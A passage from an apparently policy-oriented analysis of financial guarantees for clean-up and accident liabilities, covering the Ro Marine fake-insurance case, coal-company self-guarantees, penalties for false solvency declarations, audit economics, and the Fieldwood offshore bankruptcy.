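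A ship's insurer normally gives the shipowner a certificate, often called a Blue Card, and the country that registers the ship (the flag state) relies on it to issue an official certificate. Inspectors in other countries can then ask to see the ship's papers. IMO's *Legal Committee, 101st session, 28 April to 1 May 2014* (2014), a page by the UN shipping agency, describes guidance that states should accept a Blue Card from a member of the International Group, an association of established marine insurers, if they can verify it on the insurer's website. The group's 12 members cover about 90% of world shipping, according to Espeland and colleagues.

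Ro Marine did not belong to this group, but it also had a website where anyone could look up a ship and apparently confirm that it was insured. The site's server was in St Petersburg. The company gave the Norwegian Shipowners' Association's address as its own, although the association said it had never had an agreement with the company. Eleven flag states listed Ro Marine as an approved insurer. A representative of one of them, Barbados, learned of the deception only when NRK called.

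The fraud came to light when an insurance specialist in Ghana asked Norway's financial regulator to verify a letter in which it appeared to approve Ro Marine. Staff saw at once that the letter was false, according to Reuters' *Firm Issued Fake Insurance for Russian Oil Tankers, Norway's FSA Says* (2025). It cited Norwegian law that did not exist, and its named signatory had never worked at the regulator. Any of the 11 flag states could have made the same inquiry.

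The regulator received the letter in September 2024 but did not publish a warning until March 25, 2025. It had told Norway's export-control agency in January, but nobody told neighbouring countries. On March 12, Finnish inspectors checked the tanker *Achilles*, accepted its Ro Marine papers and let it continue. Finland and Denmark first heard about the problem from journalists on March 24. Finnish authorities counted 22 ships with Ro Marine papers in four months of checks.

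A firm that must have insurance may be happy with a worthless policy, because the victims of an accident would bear the loss. One broker told NRK that Ro Marine had cheated him and his clients, but one customer said that he and several others had known exactly what they were buying. The authority therefore cannot expect customers to expose a bad insurer. Ro Marine told Reuters that it operated within the rules, and a police investigation was still open in January 2026.

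Some authorities ask more of unfamiliar insurers. The UK government's *Approved Insurer Criteria* call for evidence of solvency, such as audited accounts, and ask which other countries have accepted or refused the insurer's certificates. Acceptance elsewhere can mislead if each country relies on another's approval. Many flag states did not know what the international conventions required of them, according to *Revised IMO guidelines for accepting insurance certificates* (2024), a notice from the marine insurers' association IUMI about work on new guidance.

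After the exposure, flag states ordered dozens of ships to stop sailing, and the EU began requiring proof of insurance from all ships in its waters. Norway started asking foreign oil tankers for their certificates in August 2025, but the scheme was voluntary, according to the Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Measures against the shadow fleet*. Collecting more certificates helps only if someone also checks the insurers named in them.

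### Events between yearly updates

A truthful declaration can become outdated within days. The example firm needed $300m in working capital and had $310m before the write-off, so a cash dividend of $11m would have put it below the requirement. A larger dividend could remove the assets the authority was relying on. Lenders guard against this by limiting dividends in loan agreements and requiring borrowers to report major changes. An authority that accepts a self-guarantee is in a similar position to an unsecured lender and could ask for the same protections.

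Four kinds of event should make the authority look again:

- **A downgrade.** A firm that qualified through its credit rating may lose that qualification overnight. The authority can monitor ratings itself without waiting for the firm to report.
- **A large dividend or share buyback.** Both pay cash to shareholders and reduce net worth, while the clean-up obligation stays the same.
- **A spin-off.** If the firm gives its shareholders a separate company with $300m of tangible assets and $100m of debts, its own tangible net worth falls by $200m. It may instead put its dangerous sites in the new company and keep the valuable assets. The old guarantee should then remain in force until the new company has provided its own.
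- **A sale of assets.** Selling a factory for $200m in cash can make the ratios look better, because it raises working capital. But cash is easier than a factory to pay out to shareholders or move abroad, so the authority needs to know where it will go.

New secured borrowing deserves the same attention, because it puts another creditor ahead of the authority but may barely change net worth.

The hazardous-waste rules do not make a firm report each of these events as it happens. The EPA can demand financial reports at any time if it reasonably believes that a firm no longer qualifies, but somebody has to notice the problem first. Without such a demand, a firm whose financial year matches the calendar year could fall below the limits in January 2025 and stay there. The test would use its year-end accounts, so the firm would have until March 31, 2026 to notify the authority and until April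 30 to replace the guarantee. That is almost 16 months after its decline, long enough for many firms to go bankrupt.

### Deadlines for a replacement

The deadlines depend on how the guarantee was lost. The table gives federal rules, which a state may make stricter.

| Event | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Waste firm's year-end accounts show that it fails the test | Notify the authority within 90 days of year-end and replace the guarantee within 120 days of year-end |
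| EPA finds during the year that a waste firm no longer passes | Replace it within 30 days of being told |
| Parent cancels its guarantee for a waste firm | Replace it within 90 days of the cancellation notice, or the parent must provide a replacement |
| Waste firm's bank, surety, insurer or trustee goes bankrupt or loses its authority to operate | Replace the guarantee within 60 days |
| Waste firm itself enters bankruptcy | Notify the authority within 10 days |
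| Coal company no longer qualifies for a self-guarantee | Notify the authority immediately and replace the guarantee within 90 days, or stop mining and restore the land |

Short deadlines reduce the time during which the public is unprotected, but they give a struggling firm less time to find a guarantor.

The amount of a guarantee may also need to change, and a healthy firm can usually provide more. The operator of a mine on Navajo land left some costs out of its estimate, and federal officials did not notice at first. When they later asked for another $5.7m to cover those costs and inflation, the operator provided it, according to GAO. A coal company in Utah stopped mining in 2012 and filed for bankruptcy in 2013. The state reviewed its $445,000 guarantee in 2014 and asked for about $195,000 more, but the company could not provide it. The state collected the original guarantee in 2017 and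 expected it to be enough after all.

### The coal bankruptcies

The most important test of replacement rules came when coal prices and demand fell in the 2010s. Three of the largest US producers, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, had given self-guarantees for much of their restoration work. Alpha filed for bankruptcy in August 2015, Arch in January 2016 and Peabody in April 2016. Federal regulators put the three companies' combined self-guarantees at about $2bn. *GAO Says Get Rid of Self Bonding*, an article by McFerrin for a West Virginia conservation group, gives a figure of $2.3bn. Both figures exceed the $1.16bn of self-guarantees that all US coal companies had outstanding in 2017.

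Wyoming, the largest coal-producing state, had to deal with Alpha first. In 2015 it decided that the company no longer qualified for self-guarantees and ordered it to replace $411m of them. The company entered bankruptcy without doing so. GAO, which does not name the company, reports that the rules then allowed Wyoming to make the company stop mining and restore the land, but that losing the income from mining would have made it less likely to finish the restoration.

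Wyoming let the company continue mining without a valid guarantee. In return for delaying enforcement, the state received a $61m claim that would rank ahead of other creditors' claims if the company were liquidated. This covered 15% of the $411m, and the state would have had to compete with other creditors for the remaining $350m. Wyoming later made similar agreements with Arch and Peabody.

Alpha replaced the self-guarantee as part of its bankruptcy settlement, about 17 months after the state's order. All three companies reorganised instead of closing down, and by late 2017 they had replaced their self-guarantees or were expected to. Wyoming's decision to wait turned out well, but that depended on creditors and buyers believing the mines were still worth running. If the companies had been liquidated, the state would probably have had to pay for much of the restoration.

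The bankruptcies also showed how much the rules depended on conditions in 1983, when OSMRE wrote them for states without financial experts. Its officials told GAO that large coal companies had since become so complex that regulators often needed such experts. They also said that regulators would find it hard to reject a subsidiary that passed the test, even if they knew its parent company was in trouble, because the rules covered only the applicant's finances.

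In August 2016, OSMRE advised states to check whether companies with self-guarantees still qualified for them, and to accept no new ones until the coal market recovered. OSMRE did not expect a recovery before 2021. It also agreed to consider new rules after WildEarth Guardians, an environmental group, petitioned for them. According to McFerrin, the petition drew 117,191 public comments, and only 14 distinct comments opposed it. After the change of administration, the Department of the Interior withdrew the advice and said in October 2017 that it was reconsidering whether new rules were needed.

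Some states acted on their own. Virginia stopped accepting self-guarantees, and Wyoming was considering stricter criteria when GAO reported in 2018. Wyoming still held $426m of self-guarantees in 2017, about a fifth of its total for coal mines. GAO recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-guarantees, both because the test was weak and because a company is least able to buy a replacement when regulators most need it to have one.

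### The replacement trap

At the bond prices BOEM published for offshore companies in 2018, a company with $400m of obligations would face these terms as its credit rating fell:

| Credit rating | Yearly premium | Collateral |
|---|---|---|
| A− or better | $2m | None |
| BBB+ to BBB− | $6m | $40m |
| BB+ to B− | $12m | $140m |
| CCC+ or worse | $28m | $300m |

Coal companies may pay different prices, but the pattern is likely to be similar. A company that could once have replaced its self-guarantee for $2m a year may later need to find $300m of collateral when it is already short of cash. If the regulator insists, the company may have to stop mining, lose the income it needs for both the bond and the restoration, and go bankrupt, which is the risk the bond was meant to protect against.

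A regulator who gives in may be acting sensibly. Suppose the company has a 30% chance of failing if the regulator waits, and the public would have to pay $320m of the $400m if it failed. The expected cost of waiting is then $96m. If the regulator demands a bond at once, the company has a 60% chance of obtaining one and a 40% chance of failing, so the expected cost is $128m. If a failure costs the public the same in both cases, demanding the bond is worthwhile only if it is less likely than waiting to ruin the company.

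Waiting may be worse than this suggests, because the company can dig up more land or sell its best assets in the meantime. The larger problem is that if companies expect the regulator to back down when they are in trouble, they have less reason to buy a bond while they can afford one, so the legal deadline does little to influence the firms it was written for.

An earlier trigger is the best solution. A regulator could require a company to replace its self-guarantee as soon as its rating falls below A−, while the collateral would still be $40m rather than $300m. It could also phase in the change, requiring outside cover for a quarter of the obligation at the first downgrade and more at each later one. Some companies would pay for bonds they turned out not to need. Ratings can also fall several steps at once, particularly when a whole industry declines, so an early trigger would not always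 leave enough time. Requiring some outside cover from the start, as Nevada does for metal mines, would leave less to replace in a crisis.

The trap is less severe for guarantees against future accidents. A mine that closes still has to be restored, so shutting it down makes the restoration due sooner. A firm that stops launching rockets or shipping oil creates no new risk of a launch accident or spill, although it may still owe damages for past ones. A regulator can therefore suspend a dangerous activity until the firm finds a new guarantor, and the public is safer even if the firm never resumes.

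## Penalising false declarations

A firm that would fail a financial test can avoid paying for a bond by overstating its wealth or leaving sites off its list. Checks will expose some of these lies. Whether a penalty deters the others depends on its size, the chance of getting caught, and what a prosecutor has to prove.

### What US prosecutors must prove

Three US offences could apply to a false declaration about a hazardous-waste site. The most general, *18 U.S. Code § 1001*, covers anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement to the federal government or conceals a material fact from it. A fact is material if it could influence an official's decision.

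The second offence applies only to hazardous waste and covers the documents that firms file or use to comply with the rules. It includes omitting material information as well as making false statements, according to EPA's *Criminal Provisions of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA)*. A finance chief who knowingly omits a site with $50m of obligations therefore commits the same offence as one who inflates the firm's net worth.

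The third comes from section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and finance chief of a company that reports to the US securities regulator must certify its periodic accounts. FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* lists the penalties for officers who certify accounts they know do not meet the requirements. These penalties are the heaviest of the three. But the offence covers only the accounts behind a financial test, not the clean-up estimates or the list of sites, and it does not apply to most private companies.

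All three offences require knowledge. If a finance chief declares $50m of clean-up obligations when the true figure is $80m, the prosecutor must prove that they knew $50m was wrong, perhaps with an engineer's email. US courts treat deliberately avoiding the truth as a form of knowledge, but carelessness is not enough. An officer who asks few questions may therefore be safer from prosecution than one who investigates, finds a problem and signs anyway.

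### The UK solvency declarations

UK law takes a stricter approach in two situations where shareholders could take money that creditors need.

Directors must declare a company solvent before its shareholders can wind it up voluntarily with a liquidator of their choice. Under *Insolvency Act 1986, Section 89*, the directors, or most of them if there are more than two, must declare that they have made a full inquiry into the company's affairs and believe it can pay its debts in full, with interest, within a stated period of no more than 12 months. The declaration must include a statement of the company's assets and liabilities. A director who makes it without reasonable grounds for this opinion commits an offence, even if the opinion is sincere. If the company has not paid or provided for its debts by the deadline, the law presumes that the director lacked reasonable grounds unless the director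 shows otherwise.

The other situation is a reduction of share capital, which a company can use to return money to its shareholders. This normally needs a court's approval. Under sections 642 and 643 of the Companies Act 2006, a private company can avoid going to court if every director signs a solvency statement in the 15 days before the shareholders vote. *Part 17 A company's share capital* requires each director to believe that the company can pay its debts now and for the next year, including debts that might arise. Signing without reasonable grounds is again an offence, though there is no presumption against the directors if debts go unpaid. According to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*, a director can block the procedure by refusing to sign, unless that director resigns.

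*Schedule 10 Punishment of Offences under this Act* (2024) sets the penalty for a false declaration of solvency and allows up to seven years in prison for several kinds of fraud connected with a winding up.

| Offence | State of mind | Maximum penalty for an individual |
|---|---|---|
| False statement to the US government | Knowing and willful | 5 years in prison and a fine |
| False statement under US hazardous-waste law | Knowing | 2 years and $50,000 per day of violation; double for a repeat offence |
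| False certification of US company accounts | Knowing | 10 years and $1m |
| The same | Willful | 20 years and $5m |
| UK declaration of solvency | No reasonable grounds | 2 years and a fine |
| UK solvency statement | No reasonable grounds | 2 years and a fine |

The UK offences carry shorter sentences than most of the American ones but are easier to prove. In the example above, a prosecutor under a UK-style law would need to show only that the finance chief had no good reason, such as a recent engineering estimate, to believe the $50m figure. This would give officers a reason to commission such estimates. But some honest officers will refuse to sign, or will pay for unnecessary advice, for fear that a court will later find their grounds too weak.

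A law can also combine the two standards. Until March 2024, the UK offence of filing false company documents, in *Part 35 The registrar of companies* (2022), required proof that the person acted knowingly or recklessly. *Part 1 Companies etc* describes the two offences that now apply. A person who files a false document without a reasonable excuse faces a fine, while one who does so knowingly faces up to two years in prison. This seems a good model for financial guarantees, because the authority can punish careless officers without proving that they lied, and only those who knowingly file false documents risk prison.

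#### How the courts apply them

British courts have been strict about debts that might never arise. Novalpina, an investment firm, declared itself solvent in May 2023. That October the NOAL group of companies sued it for about €287m, a claim the declaration had not mentioned. NOAL later reduced the claim to about €14m, and the liquidators' lawyers gave it a 10% to 15% chance of success. In 2025 the High Court nevertheless held that the liquidators could not ignore it. Croston and Cox explain in *Novalpina and the Interpretation of Solvency in Members' Voluntary Liquidations* that the test was whether the firm could pay all its debts in time, including disputed ones, rather than whether its assets exceeded its liabilities. An appeal was pending in early 2026. The ruling concerned how to wind up the firm, not whether anyone had committed a crime, but the same approach would suit guarantees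 for accidents, since ordinary accounts can leave out debts that might never arise.

Directors can also lose their own money. LRH Services paid its shareholder about £21.3m in 2009 after its directors signed a solvency statement. It still owed rent on several commercial properties, and when an occupier stopped paying, it could not cover the rent and went into liquidation in 2010. The High Court held three directors personally liable for potentially the whole £21.3m, according to Pinsent Masons' *Directors personally liable for invalid solvency statement and breach of duty*. One had signed without looking into the company's liabilities, assuming that its parent company would help, though it had given no guarantee. Another had planned the reorganisation and resigned hours before the signing. The third joined later and approved the payment without asking whether anyone had justified it.

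In an earlier case, the court held that a solvency statement can be valid if the directors honestly believed it, even without reasonable grounds. Directors who lacked such grounds might therefore be guilty of an offence while the payment to shareholders remained lawful. In the LRH case, the court asked whether the signing director had considered the company's possible debts and the assets available to pay them, and found that he had not. It did not ask whether his opinion was reasonable.

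In 2026 a High Court judge found a declaration by Greenbank Technology void because one director had not sworn it before a solicitor or other authorised person. The company was solvent but ended up in the procedure for insolvent companies. According to Restructuring GlobalView's *Why getting a statutory declaration right really matters in an MVL* (2026), the judge worried that excusing the mistake might cast doubt on the criminal penalty. An authority that wants to punish false declarations should therefore reject an improperly sworn one when it arrives, while the firm can still correct it.

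#### Whether the declarations are reliable

The Insolvency Service's *Members' Voluntary Liquidations* (2026) examined 2,309 solvent liquidations that began between 2016 and 2024. In 95% of the completed cases, creditors received their money within 12 months. Only seven of the 2,309 companies turned out to need the procedure for insolvent companies.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because 69% of the completed cases involved companies with no recorded debts. If the study counted those companies as paying on time, about one in six of the companies with debts did not pay within 12 months. Some of those that missed the deadline may have set the money aside, which would avoid the presumption against their directors. The only enforcement outcome in the study was one director's agreement not to run companies for a time. This makes it hard to attribute the good results to the threat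 of prosecution.

Another explanation is that an independent liquidator takes over the company and has to pay its debts, so a false declaration of solvency is likely to come to light within about a year. A false self-guarantee may go unnoticed for decades, because nobody asks the firm to pay until it closes a site or has an accident.

### How large the penalty must be

To deter a firm that cares only about money, the penalty for a false declaration must exceed the gain from lying divided by the chance of getting caught. Suppose a false declaration saves a firm $2m a year, and the authority catches 5% of such declarations. The firm would pay 5% of the penalty on average, so the penalty must exceed $2m ÷ 0.05, or $40m.

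US courts often could not impose a $40m fine. Under general federal sentencing law, the maximum fine for a company convicted of a serious offence is usually the greater of $500,000 and twice the gain or loss from the crime. Twice the gain here is $4m, which would make the expected fine $200,000, a tenth of what the firm saves. The hazardous-waste fine could go higher, but even at $50,000 a day it would take 800 days to reach $40m.

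A larger fine would not help if the firm could not pay it. A firm with $10m can lose no more than $10m, so at a 5% chance of detection its expected loss is at most $500,000. The judgment-proof problem therefore applies to penalties as well as accidents. To deter this firm, the authority must catch more than 20% of false declarations, or someone else must also face a penalty.

The firms with the strongest reason to lie are often the hardest to deter. At BOEM's 2018 prices, a company rated CCC+ or worse would pay $3.5m a year in premiums for a $50m bond. If it had only $10m to lose, the authority would need to catch more than 35% of false declarations to deter it.

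Keeping old declarations and rechecking them can help deter lies. If the authority has a 5% chance each year of discovering a lie and can punish it for five years, the usual time limit for federal crimes, it has a 23% chance of catching any one lie. The penalty needed to deter that lie falls from $40m to $8.8m, which the firm with $10m could pay. But if the firm lies every year for five years, the penalties needed total $44m, far more than it has, so after the first lie it has little left to lose from the others.

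#### Penalties for the person who signs

Prison and the loss of a career do not depend on the firm's wealth. A personal penalty may also deter lying even if it is smaller than the fine the firm would need to face, because the officer who signs usually gets only a small share of the gain. For example, if a finance chief would earn a $100,000 bonus by lying, a 5% chance of a penalty they would pay more than $2m to avoid is enough to deter them.

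But the owners could offer the officer more. They save $2m and face an expected fine of only $500,000, so they could pay up to $1.5m for the signature without expecting a loss. To deter the officer, the personal penalty would then have to be as bad as losing $30m. Rules that stop firms from reimbursing an officer's fines make such a deal harder, and nobody can fully compensate an officer for a prison sentence.

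### How often to check

Economists have studied how to combine penalties with costly checks. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered a lender who can learn a borrower's income only by paying for an audit. If audits cannot be random, the best contract resembles an ordinary loan. The borrower repays a fixed sum, and the lender audits only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay.

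Self-guarantees tempt firms to overstate their wealth. A firm that admits failing the financial test has to buy a bond, so the authority doesn't need to audit its finances. The authority should concentrate on firms that claim to pass, including those whose paperwork shows no problems.

The regulator does not have to audit every firm that claims to pass. *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) showed that random audits can keep firms just as honest at lower cost. Suppose 100 firms claim to pass, each could save $2m by lying, and a thorough audit costs $200,000.

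| Most each firm could lose | Audits needed, just over | Yearly cost of audits |
|---|---|---|
| $5m | 40 | $8m |
| $10m | 20 | $4m |
| $40m | 5 | $1m |

Auditing every firm would cost $20m. Heavier penalties save money because they allow fewer audits, but only up to the amount that firms can pay. The table assumes that audits always detect false declarations. If they detected only half, the authority would need twice as many audits. The authority should also audit poorer firms more often, since they have less to lose.

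Mookherjee and Png also found that the best scheme rewards people when an audit shows they told the truth. In the second row, the authority could charge every firm about $182,000 and pay $1m to each firm that passes an audit, so an honest firm would break even on average. A liar would risk losing the $1m as well as its own $10m, so the authority could audit slightly more than 18 firms instead of 20. The saving is small in this example, and a regulator might struggle to explain why it was paying firms to obey the law.

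A more serious practical problem is that if the threat of penalties deters firms from lying, auditors will find no lies, and a regulator short of money will be tempted to cancel the audits. Firms that expect this have a reason to start lying. Requiring a minimum number of audits by law and publishing the results would make the threat more believable.

The EPA's records of guarantees, which Stephenson already found lacking in 2005, have been too poor to show how many false declarations the agency misses, so it has had no good basis for choosing a penalty.

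### Remedies beyond fines

#### Prosecuting executives

Long maximum sentences do little if juries rarely convict. The first major test of the Sarbanes-Oxley certification offence was the trial of Richard Scrushy, founder of the healthcare company HealthSouth. An Alabama jury acquitted him of all charges in 2005, although several of the company's financial executives had pleaded guilty, according to The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*. A civil court, where the standard of proof is lower, later ordered him to pay nearly $2.9bn over the fraud.

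A federal task force on corporate fraud counted only three finance chiefs whose convictions rested directly on Sarbanes-Oxley violations, according to the trade magazine CFO. Prosecutors convicted others of securities fraud and similar crimes, and more than three-quarters of the convictions came from plea deals, so the certification offence may have helped by pressuring defendants. Even so, Duke law professor Buell (2024) argues that prosecuting individuals is a less promising deterrent to major corporate crime than people believe. Convictions of senior executives are especially uncertain in the largest companies. Buell recommends more attention to prevention, particularly the design of regulations.

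A signed declaration should make prosecution easier because it identifies who vouched for the figures. It doesn't prove what that person knew, so the reasonable-grounds standard could matter more than a longer prison sentence.

#### Bans and licences

Banning a director avoids some of these difficulties because it does not require a criminal conviction. In the UK, a director can agree to a ban without going to court. The director promises not to help form or manage a company for up to 15 years without a court's permission, according to Insolvency Law Academy's *Company Directors Disqualification Act 1986* (1986). A ban could be a severe penalty for a 45-year-old finance chief, but it would barely affect one about to retire.

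Suspending or cancelling a firm's licence can take more from it than a fine can. Suppose the firm with $10m also expects its licence to bring in future profits worth $30m. It might not be able to borrow against those profits to pay a fine, especially after officials have caught it lying. Losing both the money and the licence would cost it $40m, which is the penalty needed to deter a lie that has a 5% chance of being detected.

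The threat is less credible against a mine, which may need its income to pay for restoration. A better order might let the mine keep running under an outside manager, with its profits going into a trust for restoration. Managers who lied would still lose control, and shareholders would lose their dividends.

#### Whistleblowers and auditors

Employees in a firm's finance department may know about a lie that an outside audit would miss. The US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1m. A similar reward for reporting false guarantees could raise the chance of detection, which is especially valuable when firms cannot pay large fines.

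But the same lack of money would limit the reward. A 20% share of a $10m fine is worth $2m only if the authority can collect the fine. The authority could solve this by paying rewards from a fund to which every firm with a self-guarantee contributes. It would also need to protect employees from dismissal and check tips carefully, since some will be mistaken or malicious.

The law could make auditors liable for up to $30m if they carelessly approve a false declaration. They would then have good reason to check more thoroughly, and the authority would have a solvent company to sue. But auditors currently vouch for only part of the declaration, and courts often limit who can sue them for negligence, so the law would have to state which figures they must check and that they owe a duty to the authority. Auditors would then charge more and might refuse the riskiest clients. That would be acceptable,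 because a firm that cannot find an auditor can still try to buy a bond.

### Penalties in practice

There are few well-documented cases of firms lying about their guarantees. The clearest case in Boyd's review is Ekco Housewares, which failed for years to provide the guarantee required for a hazardous-waste site. It then filed an insurance policy that it knew had unacceptable exclusions, and backdated it to hide the gap. Ekco argued that it needed no guarantee because the site had taken no new waste after 1984. A federal court rejected this argument and imposed a civil penalty of $4.6m. In 1995 an appeals court reduced the penalty only slightly, saying that its deterrent message was "sorely needed".

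The other penalties Boyd lists were for missing or outdated guarantees rather than lies, and most were much smaller. Three firms received penalties of $1,200, $1,900 and $7,000. Standard Tank Cleaning had to pay $145,313 for six years without proper cover, or about $24,000 a year. Harmon Electronics received a penalty of $251,875 for four years, or about $63,000 a year, but courts later overturned it because Missouri had already settled with the company.

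All of these cases were civil or administrative. Boyd's review dates from 2001 and its enforcement cases come mainly from hazardous-waste sites and fuel tanks, so there may be criminal convictions in other industries or later years. Its cases still suggest the usual penalty was too low. At a premium of 1.5%, a $5m bond costs $75,000 a year, more than Standard Tank or Harmon was told to pay for each year without proper cover. A firm that needed such a bond could have saved money by going without one, even if it was certain to be caught.

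## Collecting when the firm fails

A guarantor pays only after someone makes a valid claim. If a firm abandons a hazardous-waste site, the form and wording of its guarantee determine how soon the authority gets the money.

### Making a claim

#### Surety bonds

Normally only the party named in the bond, in this case the authority, can claim on it. The authority must first establish that the firm has defaulted. Under federal hazardous-waste rules, this takes a formal finding that the firm failed to close the site as its permit requires. The surety then investigates. Under a performance bond, it can hire a contractor to close the site or pay up to the penal sum into a trust set up for the work. If the work would cost $35m, the surety saves $15m by doing it. Because the surety also has a reason to do the work cheaply, the authority needs to inspect the result.

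A surety can argue that the firm did not default, that the costs fall outside the bond, or that the claim came too late. Because a surety guarantees a particular obligation, a court may also release it if the authority later made that obligation riskier without the surety's consent, or gave up collateral the surety was relying on. A regulator that let a mine double in size under an old bond might face this defence.

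The authority can insist on wording that removes most of these arguments. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), a ruling in the Fieldwood bankruptcy described below, quotes two bonds under which the surety had to accept a request for payment as "conclusive proof" that the money was due. If a surety still refuses to pay, the claimant has to sue, and a US federal agency generally has six years to do so.

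#### Letters of credit

Once the authority presents the documents listed in a letter of credit, US commercial law gives the bank at most seven business days to pay or point out errors in them. The bank cannot refuse to pay just because the firm denies defaulting. A court can block payment for forgery or serious fraud, but otherwise the firm can pursue its complaint only after the authority has the money. The bank only provides money, so the authority must hire and supervise contractors to do the work.

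#### Liability policies

A liability claim takes longer because the claimant must prove more. An injured neighbour claims against the firm, which notifies its insurer. The insurer usually takes over the firm's defence and either settles or goes to trial. To win, the neighbour must show that the firm caused the injury and is legally responsible for it. To be covered, the injury must also fall within the policy's dates and terms. In most US states, the neighbour cannot sue the insurer before winning against the firm.

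Besides citing exclusions and false statements, the insurer may refuse to pay because the firm reported the claim late or did not cooperate. Many states allow a refusal for lateness only if the delay harmed the insurer's defence. The neighbour also has a deadline for suing the firm, often two or three years after discovering the injury. Even a neighbour who sues in time can go unpaid if the firm missed the reporting deadline in its policy.

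### What bankruptcy changes

A US bankruptcy filing automatically halts most attempts to collect from the firm. This "stay" gives the court time to gather the firm's property, called the estate, and divide it among creditors in a fixed order. Governments can still enforce safety and environmental laws, for instance by ordering the firm to contain a leak, but they cannot collect a money judgment without the court's permission.

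The stay protects the firm, not its guarantors. A bank that pays under a letter of credit uses its own money, so the authority can normally draw on the letter the day after the firm files. The Texas court's opinion lists four rulings that the stay did not prevent claims on surety bonds, because the bonds were not part of the estate. Money in a properly drafted trust is also outside the estate, except for the firm's right to whatever remains after the work. However, if the firm put up money or collateral for an existing debt in the 90 days before it filed, the court can often take it back for all the creditors, which is another reason to obtain a guarantee early.

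Liability insurance is harder to separate from the firm because courts generally treat the policy as part of the bankruptcy estate. A victim who has not yet won a judgment against the firm must ask the court to lift the stay on lawsuits, and judges often agree if the victim will collect only from the insurer.

#### Where clean-up ranks

With a self-guarantee, the authority has only a claim against the failed firm's estate. In the earlier example, $75m remained for $250m of other claims after the secured lenders took their share, so the authority received $15m of the $50m it was owed. If it had held a $50m letter of credit, it would have received the full amount. The bank would then have taken the authority's place among the creditors and lost $35m, unless it had taken collateral.

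Boyd notes that environmental claims generally have no special priority. But courts often treat the cost of making property safe while it is in the estate as an expense of the bankruptcy, which ranks ahead of ordinary debts. If the whole $50m qualified, the authority in the example could be paid in full from the $75m. A claim for money that an authority spent before the filing usually ranks as an ordinary debt. Boyd also cites a bankruptcy involving hundreds of millions of dollars in fines over petrol stations, in which most of the fines received no priority.

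#### Abandoning contaminated property

A bankrupt firm can normally abandon property that costs more to keep than it is worth. The Supreme Court limited this power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), by five votes to four. A waste-oil company had left contaminated oil at sites in New York and New Jersey. When its bankruptcy trustee abandoned the New York site, the site lost its guards and working fire-suppression system, and New York spent about $2.5m cleaning it up. The court ruled that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a law reasonably designed to protect the public from identified hazards.

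The court added that the rule covers imminent and identifiable harm, so it may not help with a landfill that could leak in 20 years. The rule also doesn't provide money for the work if the estate is empty. In practice, it is mainly useful for letting a regulator object to a bankruptcy plan and bargain for better terms.

### Fieldwood's offshore wells

Fieldwood Energy was one of the largest independent oil producers in the Gulf of Mexico. In 2013 it bought many shallow-water wells and platforms from Apache, a bigger oil company. It went bankrupt in February 2018 and again in August 2020. The second time, it had $1.8bn of debt to restructure and an estimated $7bn of clean-up obligations, according to Bloomberg Law. Reorg, a bankruptcy news service, lists Fieldwood's guarantees at that point.

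| Who could claim | Form | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| BOEM, the federal leasing agency | Surety bonds | $177m |
| Companies that had sold property to Fieldwood | Surety bonds | $494m |
| Apache | Letters of credit and surety bonds | $498m |

Even if none of these amounts overlap, they total $1.17bn, about 17% of the obligations. The bonds payable to the government covered only 2.5%. Apache could also draw on a trust that received part of the profits from its former wells.

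Several of Fieldwood's sureties had asked to be released from their bonds or given collateral for the full amount. One sued for $19.2m of collateral less than two months before the bankruptcy, according to OE Digital's *Offshore Oil Producer Fieldwood Energy Sued over $19.2M Bond Collateral* (2020).

#### Splitting the company

The court approved a plan in June 2021 that divided Fieldwood's property three ways. Lenders bought deepwater fields and some other assets for about $1bn. They paid only $105m of this in cash and the rest by cancelling debt (Chutchian, 2021, *Oil Firms Challenge Fieldwood's Reorganization Plan*). Apache's former wells went to a separate company, which had to spend the income from them on operations and clean-up. Fieldwood abandoned other leases, so their former owners faced the clean-up costs. BP, which objected to the plan along with Shell and others, estimated that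 it might have to pay $340m.

The federal government did not object, largely because the plan made more parties responsible for the wells. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, said in *Swiss Re Corporate Solutions America Insurance Co. v. Fieldwood Energy III, L.L.C* (2024) that the judge would have treated an environmental objection from the government as a veto. The government therefore had much more protection than its $177m of bonds alone provided.

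Some sureties did worse because they lost a usual means of recovering what they pay out. A surety that pays a claim normally takes over the claimant's rights against the firm, but the lenders insisted on buying the assets free of such rights. The judge agreed because he thought the sale would probably collapse otherwise. The Fifth Circuit rejected the sureties' appeal because they had failed to get the sale put on hold. A surety therefore cannot count on its right to repayment in a bankruptcy, and should allow for this in its price.

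#### Who paid

Twelve days after the plan took effect, the company holding Apache's former wells told regulators that it was defaulting. Regulators ordered Apache and other past and present owners to do the work. Apache started the work and drew on the trust to pay for it. Apache also had $350m in letters of credit from Deutsche Bank and $148m in bonds from two sureties. Two other sureties had promised to repay the bank if Fieldwood did not.

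In June 2023 all four sureties sued Apache in a Texas state court to stop it collecting. They argued that Apache had engineered the default and was charging for maintenance as well as clean-up. The court refused to block payment while the case continued, and Apache then collected all $350m from the letters of credit. The two sureties that had issued bonds refused to pay, even though they had waived "any and all defenses".

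In September 2024 the bankruptcy court held the four sureties in contempt. They had raised most of the same arguments against the bankruptcy plan and dropped them in a settlement. The judge said they could still challenge the maintenance charges in a proper lawsuit. In early 2025 Apache settled for $140m of the $148m, according to its parent, APA Corporation. Apache had asked for the money about a year and a half earlier.

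This is only one case, but the comparison is unusually direct because the same company claimed under both forms for the same failure. The letters of credit paid in full during the lawsuit. The bonds eventually paid 95%, so the waivers probably strengthened Apache's position, but they did not secure prompt payment.

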